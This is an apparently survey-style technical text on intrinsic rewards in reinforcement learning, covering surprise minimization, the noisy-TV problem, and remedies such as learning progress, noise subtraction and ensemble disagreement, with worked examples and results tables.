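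When the state includes only the positions of boxes, an agent can reach a new state only by pushing a box somewhere new. When the state also includes rotation and velocity, the agent can also find new states by turning a box or pushing it at a different speed. With full observations, even walking around produces new states, so the agent has little reason to touch a box. RND, applied to the full observations, did slightly better than counting.

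Baker and colleagues conclude that in complex environments, someone has to select by hand the dimensions that matter for the desired behavior. They made a similar choice when they started the agents and objects in one quarter of the area, so that there would be unvisited places to reach. The evidence is limited because each condition had only three runs, the last condition also added agents, and movement is a rough measure of useful behavior. Still, the bonus formula was the same throughout, and the designers' interest in boxes affected the behavior through how they defined a state.

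### Rewarding the absence of surprise

If seeking surprise were what made agents competent, one might expect a reward for avoiding it to make them useless. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, found that in some games it made them skilled. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, and the reward is

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state and $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ is a density model fitted to the states seen so far in the episode. The reward is higher for states that are more typical of the episode. The idea comes from the *free energy principle*, a theory in neuroscience that living things survive by staying in a narrow range of predictable conditions.

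In *Tetris*, the player arranges falling pieces into complete rows, which then disappear, and loses if the pile reaches the top. The model records how often each cell of the board has been filled. A cell that has been empty 90 percent of the time contributes $\log 0.9 = -0.11$ when empty and $\log 0.1 = -2.30$ when filled. New pieces keep falling, so the agent can keep the board in its usual state only by clearing rows.

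After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimizing agent played a small version of the game without dying, matching an agent trained on the game's own reward for survival. Agents trained on RND or ICM got worse over time because they built increasingly varied piles instead of clearing rows. In two *Doom* scenarios, the surprise-minimizing agents learned to dodge fireballs, while the novelty-seeking agents again got worse. A simulated humanoid trained to minimize surprise learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. Humanoids trained to seek novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

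These results limit the design explanation, since novelty matches progress only in games where it takes skill to find something new. People designed both *Breakout* and *Tetris* for human players, but in *Tetris* new arrangements appear by themselves and the skill lies in keeping the board orderly.

The familiar opening of a game attracted the agents that Berseth and colleagues trained. In *Doom*, the agents learned to die as soon as possible because dying returned them to a predictable start, so Berseth and colleagues had to switch on "god mode", in which the player cannot die. In *Tetris*, the agents piled pieces into a single tower to lose quickly, so the researchers made the board clear after a loss while the episode continued. The agents' skill therefore depended partly on changes made by people who knew that the goal was to survive. The humanoid results depended less on such changes.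 When every episode had a fixed length, the agents still learned to fall less often from the cliff and the pedestal, though they had trouble with the moving treadmill.

### Calm and unstable worlds

Berseth and colleagues call an environment *unstable* if unexpected events keep happening without any skilled action by the agent. To measure this, they estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited. Entropy is higher when the states are more varied. The table shows how much RND and SMiRL changed the entropy compared with a random agent, averaged over three runs.

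| Environment | RND compared with random | SMiRL compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| *Doom*, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| *Tetris* | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| *Space Invaders* | +1.9 | −10.2 |
| *Gravitar* | +30.8 | −26.5 |
| *Berzerk* | +17.2 | −2.9 |
| *River Raid* | −5.5 | +5.8 |

In *Tetris*, a random agent already produces about as much variety as a novelty-seeking one, so an agent needs skill only to reduce it. In *Berzerk*, seeking variety changes it more than trying to reduce it does. In *Gravitar*, agents have room to increase or reduce variety. In *River Raid*, the novelty-seeking agent lowered entropy and the agent meant to reduce it raised it, so the figures depend on how well each agent learned as well as on the game.

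A surprise-minimizing agent can fail completely in a calm environment, because it can earn high reward by facing a blank wall without learning any behavior. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) describes this *dark room problem* and addresses it by having two policies take turns controlling the same body. The Control policy earns reward for familiar observations during its turn, and the Explore policy earns the negative of that reward. The Explore policy therefore learns to leave the body in situations that are hard to bring back under control, which gives the Control policy something to learn even in a calm environment.

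SMiRL measures surprise within one episode, while RND measures novelty over the agent's whole lifetime, so the two are not exact opposites. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, made a cleaner comparison by changing only the sign of the reward. One agent earned $\log p$ and the other $-\log p$, with the same kind of density model and learning algorithm.

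In a simple maze where nothing else moved, the surprise-maximizing agent explored and found the goal, while the surprise-minimizing agent stood still. In an open area full of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-minimizing agent caught the butterflies because each catch left less movement to predict, while the surprise-maximizing agent avoided them. Neither agent's reward included a term for reaching the goal or catching butterflies.

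Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses between the two rewards at the start of each episode. It favors the one that has moved the entropy further from that of a random agent:

$$f_m = \left| \frac{H_m - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}} \right|$$

Here $H_m$ is the entropy of the states in episode $m$, and $H_{\text{rand}}$ is the average entropy for a random agent. Suppose random play gives an entropy of 100. If minimizing surprise lowers it to 60 and maximizing surprise raises it to 110, the two rewards score 0.4 and 0.1. The agent then mostly minimizes surprise, though it still occasionally tries maximizing it.

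This agent learned to maximize surprise in the maze and to minimize it in *Tetris* and in a large field of butterflies, where it caught more than half the butterflies. On simplified Atari games, it scored about as well in *Freeway* as an agent trained on points and came close in *Breakout*. It did not do well in *Seaquest* or *Space Invaders*, where the agent trained on points had about the same entropy as a random one. In those games, playing well hardly changes how varied the states are, so neither maximizing nor minimizing surprise leads to a good score.

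### F-CIP: a reward for staying where it is easy to fall

A different kind of reward suits a standing robot. Its posture barely changes, so it offers little novelty, but a small push would topple it. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) reward agents for being in such states. They call the reward forward controllable information production (F-CIP).

The calculation follows a small uncertainty about the agent's state and asks how fast it would grow if the agent did not react to it. Let $J_t$ be the matrix that shows how small changes in the current state affect the next one. The spread of the uncertainty, $\Sigma_t$, and the reward are

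$$\Sigma_{t+1} = I + J_t \Sigma_t J_t^\top, \qquad r_t = \ln\det\bigl(\Sigma_t^{-1} + J_t^\top J_t\bigr)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which adds a little new uncertainty at every step. The reward equals the increase in $\ln\det\Sigma$, a measure of the total spread.

Suppose that, in one dimension, an error near the upright position grows by 10 percent per step, so $J = 1.1$. The reward then approaches $\ln 1.21 = 0.19$ per step and stays there. In a hanging position where errors shrink by 10 percent per step, $J = 0.9$ and the reward falls to zero. The calculation assumes the error is left uncorrected, but the agent has to keep correcting errors to stay upright and keep earning the reward. Unlike a curiosity reward, this reward does not fade as the agent learns.

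Shah and colleagues trained agents to control three kinds of pendulum and a simple humanoid-like body called a gibbon. The table shows the height of the tip or head at the end of an episode, averaged over ten runs, where 0 is hanging and 1 is fully upright. APT is the nearest-neighbor bonus that Mohamed and colleagues also compared with C-TeC.

| System | F-CIP | ICM | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
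| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Gibbon | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The test favors F-CIP because F-CIP rewards states like the upright position, while a curious agent has no reason to stay there once it has learned what happens. The pendulums started every episode hanging down, so their agents had to discover how to swing up, but half of the gibbon's training episodes began near the upright position.

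The F-CIP reward also helped when combined with a simple task reward. A simulated walker rewarded only for forward speed slid along the ground and scored 0.10 on a standard measure of good walking. A walker trained on F-CIP first and then on both rewards together ran upright and scored 0.60. A walker trained directly on the standard measure scored 0.78.

Under F-CIP, the pendulum agents could earn reward by spinning freely, and a one-legged hopper could earn it by thrashing about. Shah and colleagues stopped this by adding friction to the joints, without changing the reward. The reward also needs the matrix $J_t$, which the simulator provides but a real robot would have to estimate. Although the formula contains no task, this version is not strictly intrinsic by Belikov's definition, which allows only what the agent observes.

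### The same reward in a different world

Hugessen and colleagues showed that a reward can stop working when only one feature of the world changes. They trained their adaptive agent with different numbers of butterflies, keeping the large area, the reward rule, and the designer's goal the same. With very few butterflies, the agent chose to minimize surprise and caught almost all of them. With very many, a random agent already caught plenty, so the adaptive agent could change the entropy more by maximizing surprise, and it learned to avoid the butterflies. At densities in between, it switched between the two strategies.

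An intrinsic reward can therefore pass the results standard only for a particular range of worlds, just as the optimal reward is defined for a particular range. Curiosity does well when most of those worlds resemble *Breakout* and badly when most resemble *Tetris*.

These experiments don't show how much of an agent's success in any given Atari game comes from the game's design and how much from leaked information. To find out, researchers would have to change a game's layout and nothing else. Belikov proposes a related experiment, in which limited resources keep an agent from settling into an idle routine for long. If it works, the environment would create the pressure to stay active, and the designer would have to know which pressures lead to the behavior they want.

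## Experiments with unpredictable noise

Curiosity rewards fail worst when the environment contains events that cannot be predicted. The reward equals the prediction error, which never goes away for such events. Researchers have long known this problem as a thought experiment, and they have since built it into mazes, grids and games to measure how much harm it does and which bonuses still work.

### What a coin toss is worth

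Suppose an agent can toss a fair coin repeatedly, and its reward is the squared error of its model's prediction, with tails coded as 0 and heads as 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. The agent therefore receives a reward of 0.25 per toss however long the model trains.

Now suppose the same world has a door whose behavior the model can learn. The error starts at 1 and halves with each visit.

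| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the door | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Reward from the coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After three visits, the door gives a smaller reward than the coin. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that used the door at every step would get a return of 1.98, while one that kept tossing the coin would get $0.25/(1-0.99) = 25$.

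Exploring can still earn more reward than the coin while the agent finds new things quickly. A new door at every step would be worth 100. But a finite world has a limited number of doors, and the last ones are usually far away. If the only unexplored door is 100 steps away through familiar rooms, reaching it is worth only 0.72 to the agent at the outset. The coin would yield 15.8 over the same 100 steps, so the agent stays with the coin.

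More generally, the squared error of the best possible prediction is the variance of the outcome. Burda and colleagues state the result for a reward equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. With a perfect model, the average reward is the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions. A television that picks one of 1,000 equally likely pictures gives a reward of $\log 1000 = 6.9$ per switch, about ten times the coin's $\log 2 = 0.69$.

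The coin also shows the difference between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. If the model starts out predicting 0.9, its average squared error is 0.41. Training removes the 0.16 that comes from the bad prediction but not the 0.25 that comes from chance. A designer wants to reward only the 0.16, but the agent observes one toss at a time, with an error of 0.01 or 0.81, and can't tell from that error how much is reducible.

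Events that aren't random can have the same effect if they are hard enough to predict. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but the position of each one is so hard to predict that the arm could keep playing with them and ignore everything else.

### A television in a maze and a border between rooms

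Burda and colleagues saw no such trap in the ordinary games of their large-scale study, so they added one to the nine-room maze, which was built with the Unity game engine. Agents had usually learned to reach the goal in this maze if they had a curiosity reward as well as the task reward. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing.

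They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

Inverse-dynamics features were supposed to filter out irrelevant movement, such as leaves in a breeze. They cannot filter out this television, because the picture changes when the agent switches the channel. That change helps the inverse model identify the action, so training pushes the features to represent it. Pathak and colleagues, who had proposed these features two years earlier, acknowledge this weakness.

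The experiment shows that noise can delay a curious agent, but it does not measure how strongly the noise attracts it. The published curves track how often agents reached the goal, not how long they spent switching channels. Unlike agents in pure exploration, these agents also received a task reward, which gave them a reason to leave the television once they had found the goal.

The clearest example without a deliberately added distraction comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*. In their RND paper, Burda and colleagues trained a comparison agent that differed from the RND agent only in its predictor, which received the current screen and action and predicted random features of the next screen. They expected it to perform about as well as RND except where it could exploit randomness in the game. The only randomness they had added was sticky actions.

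The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. When it stands next to the border, whether its next step takes it across depends on whether the game randomly repeats its previous action, which no model can predict. If the chance of a repeat is one in four, the error that remains after training is $0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.19$ times the squared distance between the features of the two possible screens. In the middle of a room, the same random event moves the explorer by a few pixels and produces very little reward. Its visible effect is largest at the border, where it replaces the entire picture.

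Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*. In *Private Eye*, this agent scored 33 points and the RND agent scored 8,666. The two agents scored about the same in *Venture*, so the harm depends on whether a game has a place like this. Burda and colleagues based their diagnosis on watching the trained agents and did not check it with a second run without sticky actions. A later experiment by Jarrett and colleagues supports the diagnosis, because their change to BYOL-Explore helped in *Montezuma's Revenge* only when sticky actions were on.

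### Why RND is only partly protected

RND computes its bonus only from the screen the agent has reached, so it does not matter whether the agent got there by chance. If a television shows 30 channels in random order, the predictor soon learns all 30 pictures and the bonus fades.

A screen of static with just 200 black or white pixels can show about $10^{60}$ pictures, so the agent practically never sees the same one twice. The bonus therefore fades only if the predictor learns to copy the target on static in general.

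*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tests this in a 30 by 30 grid, where each cell shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in the left half have fixed patterns, while cells in the right half show a new random pattern at each visit. The agent starts at the border between the halves and takes 35,000 steps, while a model learns to predict the pattern from the agent's position. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable left half, averaged over five runs. A model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07.

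| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND applied to the patterns | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND applied to positions | 2.22 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error permanently left the learnable half within a few thousand steps. RND did almost as badly when it received the patterns as input. When it received positions, which contain no noise, it did slightly better than moving at random. RND's resistance to noise therefore depends on whether its input contains the noise, and an agent that receives only screen images cannot separate the noise from the rest of its input.

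The results from this grid should be interpreted cautiously because of how the agent rewarded by visit counts performed. Its counts also used positions, so the random patterns cannot have misled them, yet it did much worse than an agent that moved at random. Some of the differences between agents must come from how well each learned to follow a changing reward. Random movement is also a strong baseline in an open grid with no walls.

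Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how much time an RND agent loses to unpredictable noise. Their maze had four rooms on an 11 by 11 floor, with the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent's observation included an extra number, which jumped at random between 0 and 11 at every step in one of the two rooms without the start or goal, and was always 0 elsewhere.

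The experiments compared RND with SGCRL, an agent that receives a description of the goal but no reward. SGCRL moves towards states that its network represents as similar to the goal. At first these include nearly every state, but the network comes to represent states as less similar once the agent has visited them without finding the goal, so the agent keeps exploring until it reaches the goal.

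The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room, and it kept doing so after it had found the goal. The maze had 371 places if each value of the extra number is counted as a separate place, and about three quarters of them were in the noisy room. RND visited 91 percent of the 371 places and SGCRL visited 36 percent. In the same maze without noise, RND had covered slightly less than SGCRL. RND's high coverage in the noisy maze mostly reflected time spent on noise, so it does not count in favor of the bonus as high coverage usually does.

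Noise reduced task performance slightly. The RND agent's success rate, originally 90 percent, fell by about 11 percent, and SGCRL's, originally 98 percent, fell by about 8 percent. The RND agent also received a reward at the goal, so its behavior was not pure exploration. The noise was mild too, since a single number between 0 and 11 varies far less than a screen of static.

### Paying for improvement

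Jürgen Schmidhuber saw the problem when he proposed curiosity rewards in 1991, and a remedy dates from the same year. Instead of paying for the model's error, one can pay for the reduction in that error. In the simplest version, which Bhaskara and Wang included in their grid test, the reward is

$$r_t = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

where $e_{\text{before}}$ is the model's error on a transition before it trains on that transition, and $e_{\text{after}}$ is its error on the same transition afterwards. For the learnable door, the rewards are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. For the coin, they should be zero, because tossing it teaches the model nothing.

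In practice the rewards are not quite zero. Suppose the model's prediction moves a tenth of the way towards each result. If the prediction is 0.5 and the coin lands heads, the prediction rises to 0.55, and the squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. Tails would reduce the error by the same amount. The reward for this toss is therefore 0.0475, although the model is no better at predicting the next one. Slower learning reduces this false progress, but it also reduces the reward for real progress.

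In the grid, one-step progress left a final error of 2.94, far lower than the 7.11 for raw prediction error but still higher than for random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this poor result to measuring progress from a single observation, which gives a very noisy estimate of how much the model has improved.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace that single observation with an average. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), works as follows:

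1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation and retrains at regular intervals.
2. The program keeps a queue of the model's recent errors, together with the observations and actions that led to them.
3. A second network, the error model, learns from this queue to predict the error for any observation and action. The queue dates from before the latest update, so the error model estimates how badly the previous version would have done.
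4. The reward is the predicted logarithm of the previous version's error minus the logarithm of the current version's actual error.

For the coin, both terms are $\log 0.25$ and the reward is zero. If an update halves the error on the door, the reward is $\log 2 = 0.69$. Because of the logarithm, a fall in error from 0.01 to 0.005 gives the same reward as a fall from 1 to 0.5, so the agent can keep getting reward from small improvements.

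Hou and colleagues proved that this reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information. The proof assumes Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, which isn't true if one room has a television, because that room is noisier than the others. Hou and colleagues say the theory is hard to extend to other kinds of noise and rely on experiments instead.

One experiment used the MNIST digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. ETD, the bonus for being many steps away from earlier states, kept favoring the random digits.

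In a second experiment, agents driven only by curiosity explored a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions. Averaged over ten runs, LPM agents visited the most positions in both noisy conditions: 1,434 when one wall showed flickering static, and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Without noise, ETD agents visited the most, with 1,276. The best result was, oddly, higher with noise than without, so small differences between these figures are weak evidence that one method is better.

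Hou and colleagues also tested agents on three Atari games with the task reward included. Each game had an ordinary version and a noisy one, in which idle actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM did best in four of the six versions, and the noise lowered its score in *Space Invaders* by only 3.9 percent.

An agent rewarded for progress gets nothing for trying what its model cannot yet begin to learn, even if the same experience would be valuable later.

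### Subtracting the noise

If one could estimate how random an event is, one could simply deduct that amount from the curiosity reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed this in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Their network has two outputs, a prediction $f$ of the next state and an estimate $\Sigma$ of how widely the real outcomes will scatter around it:

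$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t,a_t) \rVert^2 - \lambda\,\Sigma(s_t,a_t)$$

With the weight $\lambda$ set to 1, the coin earns no reward once the network has learned that the variance is 0.25. Until then, the noise is still rewarded as novelty. In Hou and colleagues' test with the digits, the reward for noise took about 400 training steps to disappear, compared with 150 for LPM. Before that, the random images for a time earned more reward than the predictable ones, so an agent would have preferred them. Hou and colleagues developed LPM, so they had more reason to tune it than the method they compared it with.

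Bhaskara and Wang arrive at a similar subtraction from the idea of progress. Their starting point is a reward for how much each update improves the model on everything the agent has ever seen, which would take far too much computation. But if late improvements count as much as early ones, the sum simplifies. Suppose the error on one transition is 1 when the agent visits it, and later updates bring it to 0.6, 0.3 and finally 0.1. The improvements are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and they add up to the first error minus the last. So the program can pay the whole amount at once, provided it can guess the last error:

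$$r_t = e_{\text{before}} - \phi(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\phi$ is the *critic*, a network that estimates the error that will remain after training. It learns from the errors the model makes just after each update. Its task is easier than the model's because it only has to learn how hard an event is to predict, not what will happen. In the grid, the critic came within 5 percent of the true noise level after 400 of the 35,000 steps. Its mistakes also tend to get corrected, because if it underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps going back there and collects data that raise the estimate.

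With the critic, the final error on the learnable half was 1.86, the lowest of any method that was not given the noise level in advance. An agent given the true level reached 1.74. The agent with the critic spent 71 percent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 53 percent for RND on positions and 95 percent for the agent given the noise level.

So far the only evidence for this method comes from the grid, where noisy and learnable cells lie in separate halves and the critic is given the agent's position directly. The critic also deducts any error that its own model will never overcome, whatever the cause, so a robot with such a critic would give up on the bunch of keys. That saves time, but an agent with a poor model would find little worth exploring.

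Jarrett and colleagues instead remove the randomness from what the model has to predict. After each step, their program extracts from the outcome a summary of what could not have been known beforehand, and the model uses this summary to reconstruct the outcome. For the coin, the summary is the result of the toss, so the model makes no error and the agent gets no reward. If the summary contained the whole outcome, every prediction would be perfect and the agent would have no reason to explore. The reward therefore has a second term, which grows when the summary depends on the state and action, because anything that depends on them could have been predicted.

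They proved that if the weight between the two terms is small enough, the reward is never less than the gap between the model and the true behavior of the world, so when the reward reaches zero, nothing is left to learn. Ordinary prediction error never reaches zero in a random world. However, how small the weight must be depends on properties of the learned model that a designer does not know before training, so in practice the weight has to be tuned.

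### Asking several models

An agent can also detect ignorance without estimating noise at all, by training several models and seeing whether they agree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used five forward models. Each started from different random weights and trained on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Bigl[\bigl\lVert f(x_t,a_t;\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[f(x_t,a_t;\theta)] \bigr\rVert_2^2\Bigr]$$

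The models disagree where the agent has little data because they extrapolate differently. Their predictions for the coin all converge to 0.5. If each model predicts the average of $n$ tosses, the variance between the models is roughly $0.25/n$, or 0.0025 after 100 tosses, while the prediction error is still 0.25. The curiosity reward from the coin therefore shrinks, even though the agent is never told that the coin is random.

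The reward should depend on whether the models predict the same outcome. Pathak and colleagues also tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors, which did much worse because models can make different predictions that are equally wrong.

The reward formula does not use the next observation, so the program can compute the reward before the agent acts. Pathak and colleagues used this to adjust the policy directly, without trial and error, and trained a real robot arm to interact with objects. In ordinary Atari games without a task reward, disagreement did about as well as prediction error or slightly better, so the protection against noise did not reduce performance there.

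Using an ensemble takes extra computation. In one comparison in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, ten times as many as ICM's single forward model. Plan2Explore, introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), avoids most of this extra computation because its ensemble consists of small models that predict one step ahead in the compressed states of a larger world model.

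Disagreement has another weakness, which has nothing to do with noise. Plan2Explore lets the agent plan by imagining short sequences of steps and scores each step separately. An imagined path that passes the same puzzling junction ten times therefore collects the bonus ten times. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, deduct what earlier steps on the path already cover. The name stands for conditional information gain, and the reward is

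$$r_t = \log\bigl(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}_{<t}^{\top}\tilde{K}_{<t}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{<t}\bigr)$$

Here $K_{tt}$ is the ensemble's disagreement at step $t$, and $\sigma^2 d$ is the estimated noise summed over the $d$ dimensions of the state. The last term measures how much the pattern of disagreement at step $t$ repeats the patterns at earlier steps. In that term, $\mathbf{k}_{<t}$ contains the overlaps between the pattern at step $t$ and the earlier patterns, and $\tilde{K}_{<t}$ contains the overlaps among the earlier patterns, plus the noise.

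Suppose the models' disagreement is 1 at each of two steps, and the noise term is 0.1. The first step gives a reward of $\log 1.1 = 0.10$. The second gives the same reward if the models disagree in an entirely different way, but $\log(1.1 - 1/1.1) = -1.66$ if they disagree in exactly the same way. The agent therefore gets more reward by planning a path on which the models disagree in different ways.

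Joseph and colleagues tested seven bonuses on twelve tasks, five of which had a noisy television that responded to the agent's actions. No agent received a task reward. In three noisy puzzle worlds, agents had to cross rooms and find keys to complete the task, and the experimenters counted how often they happened to do so. Agents with RND, ICM, APT or E3B dropped to almost no successes. Only agents with Plan2Explore or CIG kept succeeding, and those with CIG succeeded more often in all three worlds.

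This is the strongest test of noise resistance so far, because every method used the same underlying learner and the bonus was the only reward. It also shows that noise can affect ensembles. Their disagreement about random events vanishes only after enough data, although Joseph and colleagues argue that it vanishes by construction. In a maze that a simulated ant had to cross, noise clearly reduced Plan2Explore's coverage but barely reduced CIG's.

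In one puzzle world without noise, APT had about twice as many successes as CIG. In one noisy task, a simple product of E3B and Plan2Explore also beat CIG, and Joseph and colleagues say they cannot explain why. Their imagined paths were only about 15 steps long, and the computation needed to compare every step with all earlier ones grows steeply with path length.

### Counting the steps back

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk et al., 2018) describes an agent in a maze holding a television remote control, and calls its channel switching "couch-potato" behavior. The next picture may be surprising, but it is only one step away from the last one. The paper's method therefore rewards an observation only if it takes some effort to reach.

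A network learns to judge effort from pairs of observations in the agent's past. Pairs a few steps apart serve as examples of "near", and pairs many steps apart as examples of "far". During an episode, the program then does the following at each step:

1. It compares the current observation with those in a memory that starts each episode empty.
2. The network gives each comparison a score close to 1 if a few steps would suffice to get from one to the other, and close to 0 if not.
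3. The program takes a score near the top of the list, the 90th percentile, as the similarity $C$. The maximum would be more logical, but a single mistake by the network could spoil it.
4. The bonus is $\alpha(\beta - C)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. If the bonus is high enough, the observation goes into the memory.

The main tests used randomly generated three-dimensional mazes, in which the agent could also fire a weapon. The ICM agent learned to keep firing, because the shots produced pictures it could not predict. The weapon distracted it as a television would, although nobody had added it for that purpose. The agent with the memory explored the maze instead. It found the goal at least twice as often when the task reward was very rare, and covered at least four times as much area when there was no task reward.

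The remedy works on a television only if the network classifies any two of its pictures as near each other, including pictures it has never seen. This is feasible for Savinov and colleagues' imaginary television, which shows a fixed set of images, but harder when the images are endlessly new. ETD, which also measures novelty in steps, was the bonus that never stopped favoring random digits in Hou and colleagues' test.

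### How much protection costs

Few studies compare several of these remedies. Hou and colleagues compared them in a modified version of *Mountain Car*, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could also take an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table gives averages over five runs.

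| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33% |
| ETD | 82.2 | 53.5 | 35% |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38% |
| Subtracting estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60% |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 86% |

Adding noise moved plain curiosity from among the best bonuses to among the worst. LPM's coverage fell the least, but without noise it had covered fewer regions than disagreement. With noise, LPM led disagreement by only six regions, and its results varied by about 15 regions from run to run, so their order is uncertain. Subtracting estimated noise did poorly in both versions, which suggests that something other than noise limited it here.

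Protection against noise therefore means slower exploration or more computation, and a designer who expects no noise has little reason to give up plain curiosity. Such protection also covers only one kind of distraction. In a second experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues gave their four-room maze an extra dimension that the agent controlled completely. Nothing in it was random, and the start and the goal both lay at its zero point, so the agent never needed to move along it. RND explored 65 percent of the enlarged maze, compared with 40 percent for the goal-seeking agent. None of the remedies for noise would have prevented this, because everything in the extra dimension was new to the agent and perfectly learnable.

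## Intrinsic measures compared with scores and with human players

In the studies described so far, researchers trained agents on a bonus and then observed their behavior. It takes less computation to record a lot of play once and compute intrinsic measures from the recordings. This can show whether agents that do well on a measure also score well or play like people, but not what an agent trained on that measure would do.

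### Three measures on recorded play

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded seven agents in *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 100 million frames per agent in each game. One agent moved at random, one did nothing, and one trained with PPO on the game score. The other four trained on the RND or ICM bonus, each with and without the score. In *Minecraft*, where the task was to collect wood, they left out the two ICM agents and recorded 12 million frames per agent. In total, they recorded 26 agent-game pairs and about 2.1 billion steps.

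They shrank every screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so that screens repeated often enough to count. From the counts they computed three measures over each agent's whole lifetime:

- *Input entropy* is high when the agent sees many different screens about equally often. If screen $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of everything the agent sees, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Four screens seen equally often give 1.39. If one of the four takes up 97 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.17.
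- *Information gain* is the amount the agent's experience reveals about which screen follows from each screen and action. It grows when the agent sees a transition for the first time.
- *Empowerment* is the agent's influence over what it sees next. Matusch and colleagues measured how much easier it is to guess the agent's action from the screens before and after it than from the screen before it alone. If four equally frequent actions lead to four different screens, empowerment is 1.39. If the actions make no visible difference, it is 0.

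To compare the agents with people, they used recordings of human players, with about 250,000 frames for each Atari game and 460,000 for *Minecraft*. They measured similarity as the number of different screens that both the agent and the people saw, divided by the number that either saw. The table shows how strongly the measures correlated across the 26 pairs, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is none.

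| Measure | Correlation with similarity to human play | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic measures over task rewards to designers who want agents that behave like human players. Their results support this for entropy and information gain but not for empowerment, which correlated with human-like play no more strongly than the score did.

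### What lies behind the correlations

The similarity measure compares only which screens appeared, not what the players did or in what order. An agent that sees few screens cannot share many with people, so exploring widely raises similarity almost automatically, at least until most of the agent's screens are ones that no person saw. In absolute terms, every agent's overlap with human play was small, never exceeding 3.5 percent and falling below 0.01 percent in *Minecraft*. Matusch and colleagues also tried a second similarity measure, based on a standard way to compare two distributions. Entropy still correlated more strongly with human play than the score did, though the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.26 respectively.

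The agent that did nothing has a large effect on the results. It scored zero, saw few screens and resembled nobody, so including it raises most of the correlations. Recalculating the Atari figures from the published values without this agent gives the following:

| Game | Entropy and score: all agents | Without the idle agent | Entropy and human play: all agents | Without the idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
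| *Breakout* | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| *Seaquest* | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

With six or seven agents per game, these figures are very uncertain. But they suggest that in two of the three games, entropy separates active agents from one that does nothing, and is little help in predicting which active agent scores best.

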